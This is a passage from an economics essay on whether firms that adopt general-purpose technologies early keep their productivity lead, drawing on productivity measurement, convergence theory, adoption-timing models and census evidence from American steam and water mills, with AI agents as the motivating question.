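# Do early adopters of general-purpose technologies stay ahead? Evidence from electricity, computers and the internet, and what it implies for AI agents

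## What would count as a lasting lead?

A general-purpose technology is one that firms in most industries use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the industries that use it. Steam power, electricity, computers and the internet are the usual examples. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992) set out this definition in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, a working paper published in a journal in 1995. The further inventions distinguish such a technology from a machine that is merely useful. For example, cheaper microchips made it worth designing a digital hearing aid, and the market for hearing aids then gave chip makers another reason to improve the chip.

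In most industries, some firms adopt a general-purpose technology years, occasionally decades, before the rest. An early adopter starts well before most firms in its industry, and a late adopter starts well after them. Do early adopters stay more productive, do late adopters catch up, or do new firms displace both? The answer affects how much a firm today should worry about being slow to adopt AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction.

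The question concerns firms that use a technology, not those that invent or sell it. A maker of electric motors profits when every mill in the country buys one, while a mill profits from its motor mainly if it can make cloth more cheaply than competing mills, so we can learn very little about the mill from how well the motor maker does. Users also face costs that sellers do not. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, point out that firms differ in their co-invention costs, the costs of working out how to make the technology useful in their own business. They add that each technology brings its own benefit (steam was a new source of power, the internet made communication easier), so we can't assume that a pattern from one will hold for the next.

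### Two measures of productivity

Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. Many studies replace output with value added, which is roughly a firm's sales minus the materials and services it buys. Labour productivity is simple to compute but easily misread, because a firm can raise it just by buying more equipment.

Total factor productivity, or TFP, tries to correct for this. Economists usually start from a formula called the Cobb-Douglas production function:

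Y = A × K^a × L^b

Here Y is output, K is capital (buildings and machines) and L is labour. The exponents a and b give the response of output to each input: if b is 0.7, then 10 per cent more labour yields about 7 per cent more output. Rearranging gives

A = Y / (K^a × L^b)

and A is TFP. Researchers observe output, capital and labour, estimate the exponents (often from each input's share of costs), and treat whatever is left over as productivity. If they measure output by total sales, materials go in as a third input. Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, a survey of the field that reached its journal version in 2011, calls this leftover "in some ways a measure of our ignorance".

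Take two workshops with ten workers each, and let a be one third and b two thirds. The first has 10 units of capital and makes 10 units of output. The second has 80 units of capital and makes 20 units of output. Labour productivity is twice as high in the second workshop, but A equals 1 in both, so the extra capital accounts for all the difference.

Accounts normally count an electric motor or a computer as capital, but mostly not the months managers spend redesigning work around it. Syverson notes that output from unmeasured inputs shows up as productivity. Part of an early adopter's TFP lead may therefore be a return on training and reorganisation that its accounts never recorded as investment.

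### How unequal firms are anyway

A study might find early adopters 10 per cent more productive than late adopters. Whether that is a large lead depends on how much firms in the same industry ordinarily differ, and the differences are huge. Syverson compared plants within narrowly defined US manufacturing industries, such as saw-blade making (his example in a 2012 summary for the NBER Reporter). On average, the plant at the 90th percentile of total factor productivity made 1.92 times as much output as the plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. For China and India, Syverson cites estimates above five to one.

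*A Joint Project* (2024), from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, reports similar gaps across 86 manufacturing industries. In the average industry in 2021, the plant at the 75th percentile produced about 2.6 times as much per hour as the plant at the 25th. For total factor productivity (TFP), the ratio was about 1.7. The TFP ratio varied by industry, from 1.3 among makers of vehicle bodies and trailers to 1.8 among makers of beverages, so a 10 per cent advantage would stand out more in the first industry than in the second.

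Research on management gives some idea of how much a single cause can contribute. Syverson reports a survey by Bloom and Van Reenen that scored more than 700 medium-sized firms in four countries on 18 management practices. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of these scores was associated with 3.2 to 7.5 per cent higher TFP. The gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of TFP was 32 per cent. An adoption effect of 5 or 10 per cent would therefore be respectable, though other causes would still account for most of the difference between firms.

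Productivity differences also last. In the studies that Syverson surveys, a firm keeps about 60 to 80 per cent of its lead or deficit from one year to the next. As a rough yardstick, compounding those rates would leave 22 to 51 per cent of a lead after three years and 1 to 11 per cent after ten. By that standard, it would be unusual for an early adopter to keep most of its lead for a decade, but not to keep half of it for three years.

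The yardstick fails for the most productive firms, which are most likely to interest a student of early adoption. *Top productivity dynamics* (Amundsen and Poschke, 2026) followed about 70,000 Canadian firms from 2002 to 2014 and about 116,000 European firms from 2005 to 2022. Of the Canadian firms that spent a year in the top 1 per cent of their industry by TFP, 18 per cent were in the top 1 per cent twelve years later, and about half were in the top 10 per cent. If every firm's lead had faded at the average rate, almost none would have stayed in the top 1 per cent for even a decade.

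Their explanation is that firms come in different types. In the model that fits the Canadian data best, about 60 per cent of firms are "regular" and keep 79 per cent of a gain from one year to the next, which leaves 6 per cent of it after twelve years. Another 26 per cent, the persistent type, keep 93 per cent a year, which leaves about 40 per cent after twelve years. These firms also tend to be more productive to begin with. The rest fluctuate widely. If persistent firms are also the first to try new technologies, early adoption will seem to produce lasting leads even if it has no effect.

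Computers and the internet were spreading through business in the years these studies cover, so some of the lasting leads may come from technology. The figures describe firms regardless of when they adopted any technology. This makes them a useful baseline, but they don't show how long leads would last without new technology.

### Lasting lead, catch-up, replacement

Three things can happen to the productivity gap between early and late adopters. The early adopters may keep their advantage over the late ones for many years, which is a lasting lead. The late adopters that survive may grow faster, so that the gap between the same firms shrinks; this is catch-up. Or the gap in the industry may shrink or change hands because weak firms close and new firms enter, which is replacement. An industry can see more than one of these at once. Early adopters might stay ahead of every old rival, for instance,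 and still lose the top of the industry to an entrant, a firm that started after the technology arrived. (A firm already operating at that point is an incumbent.)

Economists have two easily confused tests for whether productivity levels are converging. The growth test, or beta-convergence, looks at whether productivity grows faster at firms that start out less productive. The spread test, or sigma-convergence, looks at whether the dispersion of productivity across all firms shrinks. Both were first used to study countries and regions. *Convergence of firm-level productivity, globalisation, information technology, and competition* (Chevalier, Lecat and Oulton, 2009) applies them to French firms by relating each firm's productivity growth to its level the year before, after allowing for its industry, region and year.

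It seems natural to think that if the weak grow faster, the spread must narrow. It need not. Young, Higgins and Levy (2008), in *Sigma Convergence versus Beta Convergence*, show why with a short piece of algebra. Suppose that every year each firm closes a fraction β of its distance from the common average, and that random good and bad luck then pushes firms apart again. If V is the variance of log productivity, a standard measure of spread, and S is the variance of the luck, then

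V this year = (1 − β)² × V last year + S

Suppose β is 0.2, S is 0.09, and V starts at 0.09. The next year's variance is 0.64 × 0.09 + 0.09, or about 0.15. The spread has widened even though the average weak firm closed a fifth of its gap. It keeps widening until V reaches 0.25, where catch-up narrows the spread as much as luck widens it. Young and colleagues' paper uses data on counties rather than firms. Across 3,058 US counties, poorer ones tended to grow faster between 1970 and 1998, while the spread of incomes grew slightly.

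The growth test can also mislead because a firm may be returning to its own normal level, which can sit permanently below the leader's. Studies that give every firm its own long-run level will then correctly report convergence in an industry where no late adopter ever catches up with the leader. A bad year has a similar effect, since a firm that was unlucky at the start will look like a fast grower afterwards. In Amundsen and Poschke's Canadian data, the least productive tenth of firms gained around 16 per cent in the following year and the top 1 per cent lost around 23 per cent, yet firms at the top tended to stay near the top.

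### Five firms

Young and colleagues also prove that the spread cannot keep narrowing unless weaker units grow faster than stronger ones. But their proof assumes a fixed set of units, which is reasonable for counties and unsafe for firms, because firms close. The invented figures below cover an industry of five firms over ten years.

| Firm | Adoption | Output per hour at the start | Output per hour ten years later |
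|---|---|---|---|
| A | Early | 120 | 132 |
| B | Early | 100 | 110 |
| C | Late | 90 | 99 |
| D | Late | 80 | 88 |
| E | Late | 40 | Closed |

Output per hour grew by exactly 10 per cent at every surviving firm, so none has caught up with another. A, for example, was 50 per cent ahead of D at the start and still is at the end. But the spread in productivity has narrowed, entirely because E closed. The best firm used to produce three times as much per hour as the worst and now produces one and a half times as much, and the standard deviation of log productivity has fallen from 0.38 to 0.15.

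Comparing averages is even more misleading. At the start, early adopters averaged 110 and late adopters 70, a gap of 57 per cent. Ten years later, the averages were 121 and 93.5, a gap of 29 per cent. A researcher with only these averages would probably conclude that late adopters had closed about half the gap.

If a new firm, F, opens in the final year at 150, A's lead over B, C and D is unchanged, but A no longer leads the industry, and the spread is a little wider than it was among the four survivors. Cunningham, Foster and colleagues examine a similar hypothesis for US manufacturing, in which a burst of innovation first brings start-ups, experiments and a wider spread, and a shakeout then narrows it. If the hypothesis is right, researchers will see divergence if they measure an industry during the experiments and convergence if they measure it after the shakeout, even if there is no change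 in how well late adopters learn.

### Selection, survivors and first use

The most serious problem in interpreting the evidence is selection. Better firms may adopt earlier, so their lead may not come from the technology. If early adopters were 15 per cent ahead before they adopted and 18 per cent ahead afterwards, adoption accounts for at most 3 points of the lead by this measure. A study that measures only the later lead would attribute all 18 points to adoption.

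Researchers have two common remedies. With firm fixed effects, they compare each firm with itself before and after adoption. This removes any advantage that stays constant over time, but not the advantage of a firm that was already improving. With instrumental variables, they find an outside circumstance that pushed some firms to adopt for reasons unrelated to their quality, and use only the differences in adoption that it caused.

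Good instruments are hard to find. Bloom and Van Reenen's instruments for management quality were the strength of competition in a firm's market and whether its chief executive had inherited the post as the founder's eldest son. Syverson reports that with them, the estimated effect of good management on TFP held up and grew. But the method requires that the instrument affect productivity only through management, and competition could plausibly raise productivity in other ways.

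Firm E illustrates survivorship bias. Syverson describes the link between productivity and survival as one of the most robust findings in the literature, so a sample of firms that lasted the whole period leaves out many of the weakest. If two late adopters have a productivity of 40, and one recovers to 80 while the other closes, a study of survivors records only the weak firm that doubled its productivity, which makes catching up look easy. The bias can also exaggerate early adopters' lead, because those that failed after adopting an immature technology are missing from the sample too.

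The best-known case comes from research on countries, in which the economist William Baumol found that productivity levels in sixteen nations had converged since 1870. Bradford De Long replied in *Have Productivity Levels Converged?* that the data covered only nations that had since grown rich, so convergence was "guaranteed by construction". De Long found no strong tendency to converge in a sample of nations that had looked promising in 1870.

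Oulton (1998), in *Competition and the dispersion of labour productivity amongst UK companies*, found that productivity among surviving British companies moved towards the average between 1989 and 1993, and that the spread between them narrowed. Because both results cover only survivors, they do not show what happened to whole industries. The effect of this restriction varies between datasets. When Amundsen and Poschke included Canadian firms that were not present throughout, the share of top firms still in the top 1 per cent after five years fell only slightly, from 27 to 24 per cent. The change could easily be larger in a turbulent industry.

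The last mistake is to treat first use as full use. Many datasets record the year a firm first bought a machine or installed a program, but not its depth of use, meaning how far the technology has spread through the firm's operations. Suppose one firm starts in year 1 and confines the technology to a single department, while another starts in year 5 and runs most of its work on it by year 7. The second firm is the late adopter by purchase date, although it has become much the heavier user. If it then pulls ahead, a study based on purchase dates will show a late adopter overtaking an early one, when the more likely lesson is that only thorough use improved performance.

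### Profits, market shares and regions

A firm can keep its productivity lead while its profit falls. Suppose an early adopter makes a unit for $8, its rivals make it for $10, and the price is $12. If new competition brings the price down to $10, the early adopter's productivity lead is unchanged, but its profit per unit halves from $4 to $2. Customers gain the other $2 through the lower price. Workers may also take a share of the gains through higher wages.

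Prices also distort measures of productivity, because most datasets record a firm's sales revenue, not the quantity of goods it made. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency*, studied industries with data on both. Plants that were more efficient in physical terms tended to charge less, so measures based on sales understated their efficiency. A firm with little competition can instead look productive because it charges high prices. Young producers tended to charge less than established ones, so sales-based figures probably understate both entrants' productivity and the importance of entrants replacing established firms.

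The most productive firms do not necessarily have large market shares. In Amundsen and Poschke's figures, the average Canadian firm in the top 1 per cent by TFP had 715 employees, but the median one had 27, compared with 19 for the median firm in the whole sample. A few very large firms pull up the average, and many of the most productive firms are small. According to Syverson, they do not take over the market because costs rise as a firm expands and customers do not regard rival products as identical.

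Evidence about regions needs even more care, because a region's productivity is an average over its firms, and the firms change. A town that electrified early could stay ahead for fifty years even if every one of its original factories closed and better ones replaced them. That would be a lasting lead for the town but not for its original firms. In the five-firm industry, before F arrives, average output per hour rises by 25 per cent although no single firm's rises by more than 10 per cent. Even the US manufacturing figures need some of this caution, since they count plants, and a company that shuts its worst plant raises its own average without improving the plants it keeps.

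## Why would a head start last, and why would it fade?

An early adopter may lead because it uses the technology more thoroughly than a late rival, or because being early gave it something the rival cannot get however thoroughly it uses the technology. *The Returns to Early Adoption of Information Technologies*, a study of savings banks and their cash machines, calls the first an advantage of level and the second an advantage of order. Once both firms use the technology equally thoroughly, the advantage of level should disappear, but the advantage of order can remain.

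Business scholars developed much of the theory for firms that launch new products. Some of it also applies to firms that only use a new technology, but other parts, such as the protection that patents give an inventor, mostly do not.

### What could make a lead last

Learning by doing means that people get better at using a technology by using it. A firm that started five years earlier has had five more years of practice, but practice usually teaches less as time goes on. *The Returns to Early Adoption* cites the economists Battisti and Stoneman, who noted that technologies can take decades to spread inside firms and doubted that learning is ever that slow. If they are right, a lead based on learning should end well before the technology has finished spreading, unless the technology keeps changing and gives the early firm new things to learn first.

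Early adopters may also shut out late adopters by hiring the few people who understand the technology, occupying the best sites, and signing up customers who would find it costly to leave. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 2012) gives the example of a customer that has trained its employees on one supplier's product and would have to retrain them on another's. Extra customers can bring economies of scale too. A system that costs $1 million a year adds $10 per unit at a firm selling 100,000 units, and $20 at a firm selling half as many.

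It is doubtful that any of this matters much in practice. Lieberman wrote in an encyclopedia entry, *First mover advantage*, that taking resources first "seldom confers a large advantage in practice". One reason is that skilled staff can resign and take what they know to a late adopter.

Complementary investments, such as retraining staff and reorganising work, are a more promising explanation because rivals can't simply buy them. In a 2018 working paper on the "productivity J-curve", Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson assume that a firm gives up output while it invests, and that the loss grows faster than the investment. For example, reorganising one department might reduce a firm's output for the year by 1 per cent, and reorganising five at once might reduce it by 10 per cent. A late adopter with plenty of money could then install the same computers as the leader within months, but would need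 years to match the leader's organisation without losing too much output. The early adopter also lost output when it reorganised, so the argument implies slow catch-up more than a permanent lead.

A permanent lead is easier to explain when the technology keeps improving. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002), a survey of the theory, describes a model by Riordan and Salant in which two firms can upgrade as often as they like. If the firms compete on price, one makes every upgrade and the other never catches up. If they compete by choosing how much to produce, they may take turns leading. Whether a lead lasts can therefore depend on how firms in an industry compete, even when the technology is the same.

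### What could make a lead fade

New technologies tend to become cheaper and better, which rewards waiting. The basic oxygen furnace, a major advance in steelmaking, dates from 1949. According to Hoppe, the first major American steelmaker to adopt it waited until 1964, and by 1980 the furnace accounted for 80 per cent of the country's steel capacity. One explanation Hoppe reports is that steelmakers were waiting for the furnace to improve.

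Strong firms may also wait. Hoppe cites research by Weiss on when makers of printed circuit boards adopted a new method of mounting components. Firms that expected large improvements tended to wait, as did those with more skill and knowledge. Comparing early and late adopters among these manufacturers could therefore understate the value of adopting early.

A new version of a technology can also erase a lead built on the old one. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip* describes a 2016 study of European mobile phone companies. The pioneers of second-generation networks had larger market shares and higher profits, but both advantages disappeared when the third generation arrived.

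Knowledge also spreads to rivals. Lieberman and Montgomery cite Edwin Mansfield's findings that imitators could copy a patented innovation for about 65 per cent of what it had cost the pioneer, and that rivals had copied 60 per cent of such innovations within four years. They also cite a study of 46 major new products, in which pioneers had the market to themselves for an average of almost 33 years around 1900, but 3.4 years for products launched between 1967 and 1986. These figures describe inventors and sellers. A firm that uses a technology probably has even less protection, since the supplier wants to sell the same equipment to its rivals.

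*Competitive Diffusion* (Jovanovic and MacDonald, 1993) models how such leaks affect an industry. In the model, laggards can imitate the firms ahead of them, and they have more left to discover. If methods of production range in quality from 1 to 100 and each firm tries one at random, a firm already using method 90 can improve only by drawing one of the ten better methods, while a firm using method 40 can improve with any of sixty. The laggard therefore has more reason to search, and succeeds more often. Jovanovic and MacDonald acknowledge that firms that already know a lot may find it easier to learn more, which would help leaders stay ahead. Their model leaves out firms that open or close, so it can explain how laggards catch up but not how new firms replace old ones.

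If leaders keep finding new methods while followers copy the old ones, the gap between them may keep widening and narrowing. Mookherjee and Ray (1991), in *On the Competitive Pressure Created by the Diffusion of Innovations*, studied an industry with one dominant firm and many small competitors. The dominant firm adopts an innovation, which spreads to the others before the dominant firm adopts the next. A researcher would find a large lead just after an adoption but a small one just before the next.

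Finally, an early adopter can lose its lead because the equipment it already owns makes upgrading less worthwhile. Karshenas and Stoneman set out the arithmetic in *Rank, Stock, Order and Epidemic Effects*, a working paper that was published in a journal in 1993. Suppose a new machine costs $10,000 a year to finance, an old-style machine costs $7,000, and the new one earns $5,000 a year more. An entrant, which has to buy one or the other, buys the new machine because it costs only $3,000 a year more. An incumbent that has already paid for a working old machine would have to spend the full $10,000 a year for the same $5,000 gain, so it sensibly keeps the old machine and becomes less productive than the entrant. An early adopter of a technology's first version is in the same position when the second version arrives.

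This kind of switching cost explains why a railway would keep a working steam locomotive, but not why it would buy a new one. Jovanovic and MacDonald point out that American railways kept buying new steam locomotives long after diesel ones had come into use. They suggest that some railways did not yet know how to run diesels well, and that learning was expensive.

### Why firms adopt when they do

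How much a head start is worth depends partly on why some firms adopt before others. Karshenas and Stoneman sort the possible reasons into four effects.

- *Rank effects* come from differences between firms. A large factory may save more from a machine than a small one, so it will buy at a higher price, and smaller factories follow as the price drops.
- *Stock effects* come from the number of firms already using the technology. As users' costs fall they produce more, the price of the product drops, and the next adopter gains less.
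- *Order effects* come from a firm's place in the queue. The third adopter finds better sites and more skilled workers available than the thirtieth.
- *Epidemic effects* come from the spread of information. The more firms use a technology, the more likely the remaining firms are to hear about it and trust it.

These effects enter a rule for when to buy. A firm should not adopt as soon as adoption becomes profitable, because waiting might be more profitable still. In simplified form, Karshenas and Stoneman's rule is to adopt when

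g + o ≥ r × P + d

The left side is the cost of waiting a year, where g is the extra profit from using the technology for that year and o is the value the firm would lose by moving down the order of adoption. The right side is the saving from waiting, where r is the interest rate, P is the price of the technology, and d is how much the firm expects that price to fall over the year.

Suppose a machine costs $100,000, its price is expected to fall by $10,000 next year, and the interest rate is 5 per cent. Waiting a year saves $15,000, made up of $10,000 on the price and $5,000 in interest. A firm that would gain $12,000 a year from the machine should wait, even though $12,000 a year for ever is worth far more than $100,000. A firm that would gain $16,000 a year should buy now. The first firm should also buy now if it expects to lose another $4,000 by waiting because rivals would hire the best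 machinists, since waiting would then lose it $16,000 in total.

Karshenas and Stoneman tested the four effects on computer-controlled machine tools in 1,056 British engineering plants, of which 267 had adopted the tools by 1980. In their 1993 paper, they report strong evidence of rank and epidemic effects but little evidence of stock or order effects. Larger plants and those in growing industries adopted sooner, and the chance of adoption rose over time. In the working paper's main estimates, plants adopted faster when more of the industry already had the tools, the opposite of what a stock effect would cause. Newer plants did not adopt noticeably sooner, despite having less old equipment to discard.

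The results suggest that plants adopted early because they had more to gain or heard about the technology sooner, and that few hurried because they feared losing their place. If that holds for other technologies, much of an early adopter's lead may come from the kind of firm it already was, and adopting late may do little permanent harm. But the test explains when plants adopted and does not directly measure their productivity afterwards. Installing a numerically controlled lathe is also a modest change compared with rewiring a whole factory.

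### How a race can use up the reward

If being first is valuable, firms will compete to be first, and that competition has a cost. Reinganum (1981), in *On the diffusion of new technology*, considered two identical firms and a new technology whose cost of adoption falls over time. Whichever firm adopts first takes profits from the other, but it also pays more. Here is an illustration with invented numbers:

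| Who has adopted | Yearly profit of each firm |
|---|---|
| Neither firm | $10 million each |
| One firm | $20 million for the adopter, $7 million for its rival |
| Both firms | $12 million each |

Suppose the interest rate is 10 per cent and adoption costs $200 million at first, falling by about 10 per cent a year. Waiting a year then saves about a fifth of the current cost. The first adopter gains $10 million a year, so it does best to adopt when the cost has fallen to $50 million, in year 14. The second gains only $5 million a year, as its annual profit rises from $7 million to $12 million, so it waits until the cost is $25 million, in year 21. In present value, the first firm is worth $102.5 million and the second $95.6 million. Reinganum's model has an outcome like this, in which identical firms adopt at different times and the earlier one does better.

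That outcome depends on both firms committing to their adoption dates in advance. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) drops this assumption. The firm due to adopt second would rather adopt just before year 14 and be first, but then its rival would rather adopt slightly earlier still. The date of the first adoption keeps getting earlier until being first is worth no more than being second. In the example, this happens between years 6 and 7, when adoption still costs $105 million. Each firm is then worth $87.4 million, less than the $100 million it would be worth if the technology had never been invented.

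The second firm still waits until year 21, so the first has better technology for about 14 years but gains nothing overall. The early adopter's lead would show up in a study of productivity but not in one of total profits, which would subtract what it paid to adopt.

Fudenberg and Tirole show that this result holds for two firms but not always for more, and that if the gain from going first is small, both firms may adopt late together. In Hoppe's own model, neither firm knows whether the technology works until one tries it, and the other can watch what happens. The firms race to adopt if success is likely enough; otherwise each would prefer the other to go first, and the second adopter does better.

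There is little direct evidence that firms race to adopt. Hoppe cites Genesove's study of American newspapers deciding whether to buy offset printing presses in the 1960s. In towns that had gone from two newspapers to one, the remaining paper was less likely to buy the presses. That fits the idea that competition speeds up adoption, although a newspaper that has lost its only rival may also differ in other ways.

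### The productivity J-curve

Complementary investment can also make an early adopter look worse before it looks better. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that new general-purpose technologies need large investments that accounts miss. While a firm makes these investments, it uses labour and equipment without producing more goods, so its measured productivity falls. Once the investments raise output, measured productivity rises by more than true productivity. Plotted over time, measured productivity follows a J shape.

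Suppose a firm normally makes 100 units a year. In years 1 to 3 it assigns some of its staff to redesigning the work, and output falls to 95. From year 4 it makes 108 with the same staff and machines. A rival does exactly the same thing four years later, in years 5 to 7. The measured gap between them then changes as follows:

| Years | Early adopter | Late adopter | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
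| 1 to 3 | 95 | 100 | Early adopter 5 per cent behind |
| 4 | 108 | 100 | Early adopter 8 per cent ahead |
| 5 to 7 | 108 | 95 | Early adopter 14 per cent ahead |
| 8 onwards | 108 | 108 | None |

Early adoption would look like a mistake in a study that ended in year 3. In years 5 to 7, the late adopter was at the bottom of its own J-curve, so a study of only those years would show a lead almost twice the size of the technology's eventual benefit.

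For growth in TFP, the 2018 paper gives a formula for the error. For one type of equipment, with h standing for the hidden investment that accompanies each dollar of measured investment, it becomes

true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = h × s × (growth of investment − growth of capital)

where s is measured investment as a share of output. If h is 2, s is 5 per cent, investment is growing by 20 per cent a year and the stock of capital by 10 per cent, then official figures understate growth by 1 percentage point a year. If investment growth later slows to 5 per cent while capital still grows by 10, they overstate it by half a point. Once the two grow at the same rate, the error in growth disappears.

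Brynjolfsson and his co-authors applied the method to the whole US economy. After allowing for hidden investment related to computer hardware and software, they estimated that TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent above the official figure. The missing investment could therefore be large, but the estimate does not compare early with late adopters. In their model, the last dollar of hidden investment is worth just what it cost, so even a large lead in measured productivity need not mean that the early adopter has made an unusual profit.

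### A simple model of the gap

The rival predictions are easier to compare in a small model. What follows is an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates. Suppose adoption eventually raises a firm's productivity by m, and that the firm realises this benefit at rate k. After s years of use it has gained

m × (1 − e^(−ks))

where e is about 2.718. With k at 0.3, the firm gains about a quarter of the remaining benefit each year. An early firm starts in year 0 and an otherwise identical firm starts D years later. The gap grows until the late firm starts. After that, in year t, it is

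gap = m × e^(−kt) × (e^(kD) − 1)

If m is 10 per cent, k is 0.3 and D is 5 years, the gap is about 7.8 per cent in year 5, when the late firm begins. It falls to about 1.7 per cent in year 10 and 0.4 per cent in year 15, by which time the head start hardly matters.

About 74 per cent of the gap remains from each year to the next. Productivity leads of every kind fade at about that rate in the studies Syverson surveys, so a fading gap in real data would not by itself show that late adopters were learning the technology.

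Slower learning makes the gap smaller at first but longer-lasting. If k is 0.1, the late firm starts only 3.9 per cent behind, because the early firm has gained little from the technology by then. By year 10 the gap is 2.4 per cent, wider than with fast learning.

Now suppose the technology keeps improving without limit, adding 2 points of productivity every year to a firm that uses it. If the late firm has to go through every stage the early firm did, it stays five years behind and the gap stays at 10 points. If it can start with the current version, the gap closes, either at once if that version works from the first day or gradually if the firm needs time to learn. Whether the lead lasts therefore depends more on whether latecomers can skip the early stages than on how fast the technology improves. A late firm can easily adopt software that a supplier updates for every customer, but it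 may not easily match a rival that has accumulated years of records or reorganised its workforce three times.

If an early adopter captures customers or sites, this adds a permanent term, p, to the gap. The table below compares the cases. In it, p is 2 points, and a late firm that starts on the current version closes its shortfall at a rate of 0.3.

| Assumption | Gap in year 5 | Year 10 | Year 15 |
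|---|---|---|---|
| One gain of 10 per cent, fast learning (k = 0.3) | 7.8 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| One gain of 10 per cent, slow learning (k = 0.1) | 3.9 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Fast learning plus a permanent advantage (p = 2) | 9.8 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| 2 more points every year, late firm repeats every stage | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 more points every year, late firm starts with current version | 10 | 2.2 | 0.5 |

The model has only two firms, and both survive. In a real industry, the late firm might close while it is 8 or 10 per cent behind, or an entrant with no old equipment might overtake both. The final table adds these possibilities and lists the pattern each condition should produce in firm data.

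| Condition | Pattern to expect in the data |
|---|---|
| The technology brings one gain, and late firms can learn it | The gap is widest when late firms start, then shrinks among the same firms |
| The technology keeps improving, and no firm can skip a stage | A steady gap, with early and late adopters growing at the same rate |
| Late firms can start with the current version | Late adopters grow unusually fast soon after they adopt |
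| Old equipment or methods tie early users to an old version | Entrants or late adopters overtake when a new version appears |
| Early firms capture customers, staff or sites | Part of the gap remains after depth of use has become equal |
| The technology needs large hidden investments | Early adopters fall behind first, then seem furthest ahead while late adopters are investing |
| Better firms adopt first | Much of the gap exists before anyone adopts |
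| Late firms close before they can catch up | The industry's gap narrows, but the gaps between surviving firms do not |

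## What happened in the mills of the steam age?

To tell these patterns apart, researchers need records that follow individual firms for decades. In the United States, such records are better for steam than for electricity. Manufacturers' handwritten census returns survive, with gaps, for 1850 to 1880, but Congress later allowed the Census Bureau to destroy its original schedules for 1900 to 1940. According to GenealogyBlog's *Descriptions of the Non-Population Schedules, 1820-1885 & 1929-1935* (2019), most of the non-population schedules had no microfilm copy. For the censuses taken between 1919 and 1939, Bresnahan, Raff and colleagues, in *Census of Manufactures Series*, list original returns only for 1929, 1931, 1933 and 1935. Researchers studying how factories electrified, including cotton mills, therefore need other sources.

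Even the older returns are incomplete. *Establishment Level Data Coverage*, a guide to them, explains that the census left out producers with less than $500 of output a year. The returns that special agents collected in 1880 from cotton, wool, iron and steel makers are lost. Fortunately, those from flour and lumber mills survive. These were then the largest American manufacturing industries, flour by revenue and lumber by number of establishments.

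### Steam and water in American mills

Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues (*Gaining Steam*, 2025) digitised these returns for 689 counties. Their data contain about 80,000 observations, each of one mill in one census year between 1850 and 1880. They also matched mills across censuses by owner's name, industry and location, so they could see which mills survived and which changed power source.

Steam and water drove the same saws and millstones, so a miller could change from one to the other without reorganising the work. Hornbeck and colleagues estimate that steam made an extra unit of output 9 per cent cheaper to produce but tripled the fixed cost of operating, since even a small steam mill employed an engineer and kept its engine running all day. Steam therefore suited large mills, while small ones often did better with water. Steam power also cost 2.4 times as much to install as water power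 in 1830, when their simulation begins, though it eventually became cheaper.

New mills were far more likely to use steam than old ones. In 1860, 29 per cent of entrants used it, compared with 8 per cent of surviving mills that had used water ten years earlier. By 1880 the shares were about 47 and 12 per cent, so entrants were still roughly four times as likely to use steam. An incumbent here is any mill found in the previous census, even one that opened long after steam arrived. The table shows what this meant for the two industries in 1880.

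| Type of mill in 1880 | Share of mills (%) | Share of revenue (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Opened since 1870, steam | 37 | 44 |
| Opened since 1870, water | 41 | 29 |
| Survivor that already used steam in 1870 | 6 | 10 |
| Survivor that switched from water to steam | 2 | 4 |
| Survivor still using water | 14 | 14 |

The third row comes closest to showing how early adopters fared. It covers mills that had used steam for at least ten years. On average they sold about 1.7 times as much as the typical mill, while new steam mills sold about 1.2 times as much. But the row measures revenue, not productivity, and includes only mills that survived. Of the steam mills operating in 1870, just under 20 per cent appear in the 1880 census, compared with 26 per cent of water mills. In the two previous decades the figures were about 14 per cent for steam and 21 per cent for water.

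Early steam mills were larger than water mills but less likely to survive. Hornbeck and colleagues attribute the difference in survival to steam's high fixed costs, which a mill had to cover even in a bad year. Steam was also more common in counties with little water power, where more mills opened and more closed. Some millers adopted steam too early. Charles Gwinn built a steam mill in Baltimore in 1813 but soon gave up on steam because water was much cheaper there.

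### Why water mills rarely switched

Most water mills that survived kept their wheels because switching to steam was costly, as Karshenas and Stoneman's arithmetic suggests. A water mill in the average county had already spent about $433 on wheels, dams and ponds that it could not easily resell. All other obstacles added $34, bringing the switching cost to $467, or about two months' revenue for the median mill of 1850.

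That percentage depends partly on Hornbeck and colleagues' assumption that the works had zero resale value, which they didn't estimate along with the other costs. Local histories give the idea some support. Two Pennsylvania mills, E. E. Locke's and the Luckenbach brothers', switched to steam after fires, when their owners had much less to lose by abandoning water. The data also provide evidence against the main alternative explanation, that experienced millers had become too good at using water to want steam. Mills that stayed with water grew more slowly than those that switched, and older ones grew no faster than younger ones.

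Mills that opened after 1830 gained most of the new business. In the model that Hornbeck and colleagues fitted to the data, steam raised the revenue of these newer mills by 144 per cent in the average county, and that of older mills by 0.2 per cent. The older mills as a group were worth slightly less than they would have been without steam, because competition from newer mills lowered their prices and switching to steam was expensive. Their loss was small because steam spread slowly and the option to switch offset more than nine-tenths of what they would otherwise have lost. The newer mills did not do especially well on average either. The model assumes that anyone can open a mill, so the profits of successful entrants only balance the losses of failed ones, and most of the benefit goes to customers.

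Early steam users may also have helped their competitors. Counties with little water power grew faster after 1850 than the mills' own savings from steam can explain. Hornbeck and colleagues infer that steam worked better where more mills used it, probably because local mechanics learned to install and repair engines. Without this effect, their model accounts for only about half of those counties' extra growth. They did not observe the learning directly. If they are right, late adopters in counties with many steam engines started with an advantage that the first adopters lacked.

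### Recurring lock-in

Only 2 per cent of the mills operating in 1880 had existed in 1850, so it seems that any obstacle old mills posed to steam should have disappeared within a decade or two. Hornbeck and colleagues attribute its persistence to recurring lock-in, their term for new firms choosing the old technology and then getting stuck with it.

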